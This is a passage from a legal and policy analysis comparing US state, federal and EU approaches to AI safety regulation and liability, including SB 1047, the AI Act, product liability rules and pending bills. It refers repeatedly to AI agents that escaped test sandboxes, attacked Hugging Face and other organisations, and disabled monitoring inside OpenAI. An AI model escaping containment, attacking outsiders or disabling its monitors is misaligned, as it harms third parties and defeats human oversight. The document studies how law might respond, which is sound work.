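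OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047 contains no argument against reasonable care, damages or penalties, and it expresses support for developing frontier models safely, so the company's opposition to the bill doesn't prove that it opposed liability. But the federal bills that OpenAI said it had endorsed would have supported research, education and a government safety institute without making developers liable for anything. A plaintiff could fairly ask why a company whose chief executive had signed a warning about extinction did not propose another way to hold developers responsible.

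In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill only if it was amended, objecting to detailed government guidance that the state could enforce before any harm had occurred. After the August changes, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It welcomed the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its protocol. It argued that if companies only had to publish their plans, they could adopt very weak ones and face little more than public disapproval, so it wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes.

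The company remained uneasy about the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before harm occurred. Its worry was understandable, since an injunction might force it to stop selling a model over a disputed risk. But Weil's objection to its position still applied, because an injunction might help prevent extinction, while liability after the event would be no use.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

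The objections in Newsom's (2024) veto message concerned which systems the bill covered and what evidence supported it. He did not criticise the duty of care, the penalties or the attorney general's powers. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, saying that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

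Newsom's first criticism was that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He did not mention that the bill allowed a state agency to lower the threshold for the number of operations. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million floor, so his criticism was sound for any dangerous model that cost less than that. It is a weaker reason for a veto, because a law that misses some dangerous models can still reduce the risk from the others, and the obvious remedy would have been to cover more of them. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

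Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how a system would be used, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". This would be a good objection to a law about biased hiring software, where the danger depends on the use, but it fits catastrophic misuse badly. A general chatbot used mostly to write shopping lists may also be able to help someone attack a water system, and the developer cannot move that ability into a separate product. Harm can also occur before deployment, since the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing the models.

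Newsom's demand for empirical evidence is harder to dismiss. In 2024 nobody had measured how much a model increased the risk of a catastrophe, and companies disagreed about which tests were useful. But his demand is hard to reconcile with his refusal to wait for a major disaster, and it faces what Shah and colleagues later called the evidence dilemma. SB 1047 was partly a way to produce the evidence he wanted, by making developers run tests and keep records of them.

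After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other experts to advise the state, and a year later he signed SB 53. That narrower law left out liability provisions (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). It also did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). By November 2026, Newsom's office was announcing next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

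### How the compute threshold would have worked in 2026

Newsom's worry about the threshold has proved right, though for a different reason from the one he gave. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. These are general models that Anthropic has learned to train more efficiently, rather than the small, specialised models Newsom had in mind.

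SB 1047's original threshold would have applied throughout 2026, so its safety rules would not have covered most of these models. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that Kaplan's figure already includes the training that follows a model's initial stage, so adding that training would not bring them above the threshold. Another commenter replies that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded it. If so, the bill would have covered Anthropic's strongest systems but left out many of the models the company's customers used.

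The agency could have lowered the operation count from 2027, but the cost condition would then have been the obstacle. An H100, a standard AI chip in 2024, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, and at $2 an hour they cost

70 million × $2 = $140 million.

If the price of computing had halved, the same training would have cost $70 million and the model would have fallen outside the bill, whatever operation count the agency chose. Penalties were also a percentage of that cost, so a developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would have faced a smaller fine or avoided the bill altogether.

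Andreessen Horowitz had expected the opposite problem, that rising computing use would bring more and more start-ups under the bill. That could still have happened to companies with less efficient methods, and the threshold would then have covered some weaker models while missing stronger ones. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high, so outsiders could not reliably have told which models the law would have covered.

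A compute threshold would let a company know before training whether it must write a protocol and hire an auditor. That makes compute a reasonable first filter for deciding who has to test, provided that a regulator can change every part of the threshold, including the minimum training cost. But the threshold is a poor condition for liability after someone has been hurt. If a model helped kill 20,000 people, it would make little sense for the attorney general's case to depend on whether training cost $90 million or $110 million.

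## The European Union: rules in advance and compensation for proven harm

The European Union handles regulation and compensation in separate laws, whereas SB 1047 would have put safety duties and penalties for disasters into one statute. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, whether or not the models have hurt anyone. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. It covers products first sold from 9 December 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made carelessness easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

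### The case for regulating first

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that the choice between regulation and liability depends mainly on who knows more about the danger, whether the person causing the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would likely sue, and what each system costs to run. Nobody could pay for human extinction or sue over it, so on Shavell's account the government should set rules in advance. Liability works much better when a chatbot harms a teenager, because the family can sue, the company can pay, and a court gets involved only when something has gone wrong.

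Regulating first also spares jurors from having to estimate the probability of extinction, the hardest task that Weil would give courts. Officials can tell a developer to secure its test environment without agreeing on whether that probability is 0.1% or 25%.

Kierans and colleagues think oversight has to start during development, because a dangerous model could escape or be stolen before its developer sells it.

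Shavell's point about knowledge favours liability, because developers understand their models better than officials do. The EU addresses this by making each developer assess its own risks and having officials check the work. These assessments can become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts despite formal compliance. Officials need enough expertise to notice when a developer does the same. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, only 40 people in the office that supervises frontier developers work on AI safety.

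### What the AI Act requires

The Act sets rules for all general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and work inside many different products, and stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". Kierans and colleagues explain that the law presumes a model has the capabilities that put it in the stricter category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The Commission can also designate models that used less, and the Act sets no minimum training cost, so a developer could not count on escaping it by training more cheaply.

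Under *Article 55*, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

The developer must also keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the kinds of large-scale harm these duties address, including weapons, cyberattacks and "loss of control". Extinction is not on the list, but an AI system that permanently escaped human control would be an extreme case of loss of control.

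A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, although Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. Under *Article 55*, a developer that has not signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The code's most important promise, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), is that signatories will "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The code is stricter in this respect than SB 1047, which would have banned the release of an unreasonably dangerous model but not further training. However, each developer proposes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

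### Risk assessments as evidence

For each model, signatories must give the AI Office a report that describes their tests and explains why they consider the risks acceptable. Like SB 1047's compliance statement, the report is better evidence than a speech, because it comes from the company and concerns a specific model.

A chief executive's warning is still useful to the regulator, mainly as a reason to question a reassuring report, as it would have been under SB 1047. But officials would have a stronger case against a report that left out a danger the company's researchers had found in the model it covered.

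In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents from a company but could not force it to admit breaking the law. If the same rule applies to the AI Act, a developer could refuse to say whether it had assessed a risk properly but would still have to hand over the assessment.

The Act also requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential. That encourages developers to be frank, but it means victims and the public may never see the most informative statements developers make about their models.

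### The Commission's powers and fines

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes informal talks with developers as the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers available if talks fail.

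The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". That is probably easier to show than the likely harm an American judge would require before granting an injunction. But a speech about extinction would not be enough by itself, because the concern must come from evaluating a particular model.

Fines have a different test. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so evidence of what the company knew matters here too. It can also fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to

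€20 billion × 0.03 = €600 million.

The EU fine is large enough to change a big company's decisions, unlike SB 1047's penalty for a first violation, but it is still tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe. The developer has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has also opened a confidential whistleblower channel, which an employee with Coxon's concerns could use to report a skipped test or a weak sandbox. Such a report would help officials far more than a prediction that AI may kill everyone.

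Technology companies say the Act will slow innovation by making them spend money on lawyers instead of engineers, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. A regulator with strong legal powers may therefore hesitate to use them against American developers.

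### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big test concerns the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments last summer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The Office then sent the companies formal requests for information.

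Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the first requests under the Act had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation, how developers monitor use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the Commission's panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on losses of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

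The Commission had not announced formal proceedings by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Officials also want to know whether the agents broke into any organisations based in the EU.

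### Whether the research exemption covers an escape

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to the incidents. Article 2, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research or prototyping before marketing them. Legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid discouraging research. OpenAI's models were experimental and unreleased when they attacked Hugging Face, so these exclusions seem to fit that case well. They would fit Anthropic's case less well if any of the models it was testing were already on sale.

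The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Commission would have only a weak argument that the agents were undergoing such testing because they were plainly operating in the real world when they attacked other organisations. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, in which a developer gathers data on how a system performs its intended purpose, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

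A better argument relies on Article 55, which expressly covers risks from a model's development. The code of practice also applies to a model's whole life, including the time before it goes on the market. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. One way to reconcile this with the exemption is that a developer becomes answerable for how it developed a model once it puts that model on the market. On that reading, OpenAI's position would depend on whether it later released the models that escaped, or perhaps their close successors.

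Pistillo, who works for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also considers whether a company might put a system into service, and so bring it under the Act, by using it for its own work. That argument would fit the agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI, which the company had already deployed, better than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union", so a developer could answer that it had used the system only in California.

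The exemption probably protects OpenAI over the July test unless the company has since marketed the models involved. If the exemption does apply, the law has a serious gap.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that did not mention software. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put it into effect. In *Faccini Dori v. Recreb* (1994), the Court of Justice held that a consumer could not enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company. A victim in a country that missed the deadline might therefore have to rely on older national law or sue the government for the delay.

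The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 law. The original text said 9 December, which would have left products first sold that day under neither law, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this.

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. As under other forms of strict liability, the developer can be liable even if it took reasonable care.

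If the hypothetical biological attack happened in France, using a model released there in 2027, a judge could order the developer to disclose its test records once the families had shown that their claim was plausible. Trade secrets would be protected. If the developer refused, the judge would presume that the model was defective. The judge could also presume a defect or a causal link if the families showed that it was likely but the technology made it excessively difficult to prove. The developer could try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it could not reduce its liability by pointing out that a criminal had carried out the attack.

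These rules would make the families' case considerably easier than an American negligence claim. The disclosure rule is a real change in many European countries, where parties cannot demand each other's internal documents as freely as in the United States. Showing that a defect is "likely" also helps more in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, than in countries where claimants need only show that it is more likely than not.

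The families would still have to argue that the model fell short of the safety people were entitled to expect. A developer might say that nobody expects a general model to recognise every dangerous biology question. The families would have an easier case if the model had obviously malfunctioned, because courts would then presume a defect under the directive. Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine would help American plaintiffs in a similar way.

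A breach of the AI Act might also help a claimant, because the directive presumes a product is defective if it fails to meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It is unclear whether Article 55 of the Act sets such requirements, because it mostly regulates what the developer does rather than what the finished model must be like.

### Warnings and the state-of-the-art defence

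A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. Warnings matter most under the directive when a developer raises this defence. In *Commission v. United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned the same defence in the 1985 law, the Court of Justice held that the test depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did. A claimant could therefore use one developer's published research against another.

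The warning would have to be fairly specific. A paper showing that a certain kind of safeguard fails would be strong evidence that a developer could have found the same flaw in its own model. The statement on extinction would be almost no evidence of this, because it identifies no defect. Countries can also exclude the defence, within limits, as Finland and Luxembourg have long done.

### Harm that the directive leaves out

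Under the directive, only individuals can claim for their own losses, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and damage to data that they do not use for work at all. Parents of a teenager who died after using a chatbot could sue, but a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The directive also does not provide for punitive damages, so Weil's proposal for near misses would not fit within it.

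Member states can no longer cap the total a manufacturer owes for deaths and injuries caused by the same defect, as the 1985 law let them do. A bankrupt developer still could not pay, but the directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes for its victims, "preferably not funded by public revenue".

A manufacturer is also not liable if it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. The directive defines putting a product into service as its first commercial use in the EU. If an unreleased model escaped from a test in California and injured someone in Paris, the developer would probably have a good defence. The victim would have to bring an ordinary claim under national law and usually prove fault.

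### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. According to the Council of the European Union, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof when someone sought damages for harm that an AI system caused through another person's fault. Both individuals and companies could have used it. A judge could have ordered disclosure about a "high-risk" system and presumed that the defendant was careless if the defendant refused. If the claimant proved carelessness and met certain other conditions, the judge could also have presumed that the carelessness caused the system's harmful behaviour.

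These rules would have given claimants only limited help against frontier developers. The EU defines high-risk systems mainly by their use, in areas such as hiring and credit, so a general-purpose model would not automatically have qualified as high-risk. For systems that were not high-risk, a judge could have presumed causation only if proving it would have been excessively difficult for the claimant.

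In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among legislators. Critics had argued that the proposal was unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product liability rules. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, said that dropping it would benefit large technology companies. Businesses lose the most, because they cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive and now depend on 27 sets of national rules. The withdrawal makes little difference to existential danger, because the proposal would have applied only after someone had suffered harm.

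### SB 1047 and the European rules compared

California would have relied on its attorney general and the courts to enforce its safety duties, while the EU relies on a regulator and leaves injured people to seek compensation themselves.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | A defective product that harms an individual |
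| Standard | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The safety people are entitled to expect, regardless of fault |
| Enforcer | California's attorney general | The Commission, through its AI Office | Injured people, in national courts |
| Action before harm | Court injunction | Required safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
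| Penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Private compensation | Left to existing law | None | Death, injury, and some losses of property and data |
| Role of company statements | Binding safety protocol and signed compliance statement | Compulsory risk assessment, which the regulator can use as evidence | Research can defeat the state-of-the-art defence; courts can order disclosure of internal records |
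| Extinction-level risk | Covered as mass casualties | Covered through loss of control, but probably not during research on a model that is never marketed | No practical remedy, since nobody would be left to claim |

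## Limits on liability, and US bills since the veto

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the states that acted on frontier AI mostly made developers publish their safety plans and left compensation to existing law. American legislators have not copied Europe's combination of advance regulation and liability without fault. Illinois considered a bill to protect developers from many claims over a mass-casualty disaster, and OpenAI supported it. Congress has passed nothing yet, but some of its pending bills would make developers easier to sue.

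### The case for limiting liability

Supporters of limits object that ordinary negligence cases are unpredictable. A developer learns what reasonable care required only after a disaster, from jurors who already know that its precautions failed. A jury in another state may disagree. If the law listed the required steps in advance, the developer would know what to do and what it would cost. With a cap on damages, insurers would also know the maximum loss when they set premiums.

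Supporters also think it is unfair to punish a company for harm that good practice could not have prevented. Congress accepted a version of this argument for vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. A vaccine maker is not liable for unavoidable side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. A tax on each dose pays for a compensation fund. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the 1986 law also bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design.

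But vaccine makers need government approval for each product, and injured people can claim from the fund. A liability shield for AI developers would need similar conditions to be comparable. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that never reached the governor, would have gone some way towards this by giving developers a defence in injury cases if an approved private body had certified their model.

### Illinois SB 3444

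The Illinois bill, SB 3444, required much less of developers in return for protection from liability. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces an April WIRED report that OpenAI was backing it. The bill defined "critical harms" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, according to the text quoted in The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety plan, but PPC Land reports that it could skip this for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated.

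The bill would therefore have removed negligence and strict liability for the largest disasters but kept them for smaller ones. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer causes 99 deaths and no other serious injuries. At $10 million per life, it could owe $990 million, but it would owe nothing if one more person died.

A developer's own warnings would have mattered more under this rule, because victims would have had to prove recklessness. In the hypothetical biological attack, the families would have needed evidence that the developer consciously disregarded the danger, not just that its competitors used a better safeguard.

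Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, covered disasters that killed or seriously injured 50 or more people and would also have made developers liable for serious harm to children. There is no known report that SB 3444 became law. Illinois did enact SB 315, which will require large developers to publish safety frameworks from 2028 and has substantially the same core requirements as California's and New York's laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

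By June, OpenAI was proposing a federal framework that included liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the company for stating this as a principle without offering a workable standard. The proposal may be consistent with OpenAI's support for SB 3444, since that bill's liability shield has conditions and so is arguably not a blanket safe harbour.

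### How a shield changes a developer's choices

Opponents reply that a liability shield removes the incentive to be careful where the possible harm is greatest. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has published a model bill that would instead make frontier developers strictly liable, let victims bring class actions, and void contracts that shift the cost to someone else. The institute argues that the bill would give developers a strong reason to make models safe before release.

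Whether a liability shield weakens safety depends on what a developer must do to qualify for it and how much the developer could pay in damages. This can be seen with the three safety programmes from the hypothetical attack, which leave a 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% chance of a $200 billion loss. The table gives the total expected cost to a developer that could pay the whole loss, assuming strict liability where no shield applies.

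| Safety programme | No shield | Shield for publishing a plan | Shield for adopting at least the advanced programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $2.01 billion | $10 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $1.05 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Without a shield, this developer saves money by choosing the comprehensive programme. A shield for publishing a plan makes the basic programme cheapest, and a shield that requires the advanced programme gives the developer no reason to go further, although the comprehensive one would avoid another $800 million of expected harm for $150 million. (A recklessness exception like Illinois's would restore some of the incentive.)

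The developer with only $5 billion, however, would choose the basic programme if it had no shield, and the advanced one if a shield required it. A demanding safe harbour could therefore make a small company safer but a company as large as Anthropic less careful. For extinction the comparison hardly matters, since no developer could pay the damages and any protection would have to come from the required safety steps.

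### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Brookings describes these as risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

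The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that hid a danger its own tests had found could break this rule. Amodei's 25% figure probably would not, because it was an opinion about AI in general. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation.

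SB 53 gives victims no new right to sue, but it preserves the claims they already have. (Certain employees who work on safety can sue over retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger.) A private plaintiff might still base a claim under the Unfair Competition Law on a violation of SB 53. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let bank customers base such a claim on a federal statute even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that statute. A developer would reply that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general, but the law's wording reserves only the penalties for that office, and a private plaintiff would seek an injunction or the return of money.

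New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The final version drops the ban on release, lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it creates no private right to sue over a violation and does not affect other legal claims.

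A published plan can still be inadequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could comply while saying, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk is unimportant. It could also drop a promise by publishing a new policy. The reporting rules are also narrow. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as injury or property loss. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which helps explain why it did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

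### Why legislators preferred disclosure

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the move from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. After the veto, legislators had good reason to propose something companies would find harder to oppose. Most leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a duty to publish one added little to what they were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such frameworks, even as the federal government opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

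Requiring disclosure also let legislators avoid deciding how careful a developer has to be. In 2025 they had no agreed standard to put into a statute, and published frameworks and incident reports might help someone write one later. They could assume that victims would win compensation under ordinary negligence law in the meantime, using the published frameworks as evidence.

That division of labour was sensible for injuries that courts can compensate. It is much less adequate for existential danger, because a transparency law mostly lets a developer build whatever it has honestly described, and compensation would come too late. The preference for disclosure was a political compromise and a response to uncertainty, so it gives little reason to think disclosure is enough.

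### The federal bills and their liability clauses

After the escapes and resignations of 2026, members of Congress proposed stronger measures. The table shows the position in early December.

| Proposal | Status | Liability | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan discussion draft | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; civil penalties | Stronger laws survive |
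| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | No comparable regime reported | Stronger laws survive |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Released by its sponsor, without its original Republican co-leader | None reported; a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, deals with lawsuits | Stronger laws survive |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Product liability, including for defective design | Stronger laws survive |
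| Anthropic's bill | Leaked draft, under revision | None reported; restricts orders that block a model | Would displace the main state laws on frontier AI |

The SAFE AI Act has the most direct connection to the Hugging Face attack. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Act's liability regime as ambitious because it would make a developer liable for harm its model did to outsiders, even if nobody intended it. This would fill much of the gap that Ramakrishnan found in negligence law for victims of AI agents. Its effect will depend on whether the final text excuses developers that took reasonable care and whether it covers purely financial losses.

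The bill would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Targeted News Service reports she summarised on 19 November, has no binding federal safety standards. Trahan has put liability in a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

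The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how hard it is to write a safety standard for catastrophe. It accepts a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test resembles the cost-benefit reasoning of the Hand formula and has the same weakness when nobody can measure the probability. The text also uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which a regulator could raise but not lower. Kaplan reports that Anthropic used fewer operations than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so the regulator could not have brought those models under the law.

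The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Under the text on Congress.wiki, a person alleging defective design would usually have to prove that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by using a reasonable alternative design. A family suing over a chatbot that encouraged a suicide can point to a missing safeguard. The test fits poorly when a model escapes from a laboratory, because it applies "at the time of sale or distribution" and the model may never have been on sale. The bill does not require proof of an alternative design when the design was manifestly unreasonable, which could help someone who argued that a model was too dangerous to release at all.

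Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, focuses on when the government may stop a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

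The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

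The company reasonably wants protection from arbitrary government orders, and courts are well suited to provide it. But the imminence requirement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own warnings. Hubinger is concerned about a future superintelligence, and by the time anyone could prove that such a system posed an imminent risk, it might be too late to stop it.

The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If Congress had enacted that clause and applied it to pending cases, the clause would probably have blocked most of what the four nonprofits are asking the San Francisco court to do. Florida's request for an order against OpenAI's new models would face the same problem. After the leak, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked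 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Preemption and what would happen to ordinary lawsuits

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Developers want it so they can follow one national standard instead of fifty state ones. The danger for victims is that Congress might remove state negligence and product liability claims along with state safety statutes, without providing a federal claim to replace them.

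A few words in a federal statute can decide whether it blocks state lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The US Supreme Court rejected his lawsuit because regulators had approved the device and the statute overrode any different state "requirement", which the Court read to include tort duties. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat propeller killed a woman, and the Court let her husband sue because the statute overrode only a state "law or regulation" and separately preserved common-law claims. A federal AI law that used the word "requirement" and didn't preserve lawsuits could therefore protect developers from them much more than its title suggested. The risk would be greatest under a licensing system, because a developer could argue that the government had already approved its model.

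President Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought to challenge state AI rules, but the lawyer Lena Kempe argues in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) that companies still face claims in court.

In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed that federal law preempt certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing. Senate negotiators then discussed overriding state AI laws in exchange for imposing a duty of care on developers, in a draft that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported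 in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled by late September.

Safety groups opposed that kind of trade. In a letter to the Senate released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed. Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, two of the nonprofits now suing the developers, signed the letter. By December, none of the three main frontier bills would displace stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

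### The antitrust suit over slowing AI

A developer that believes its own warnings might want to slow down together with its rivals, but doing so could expose it to a different kind of lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

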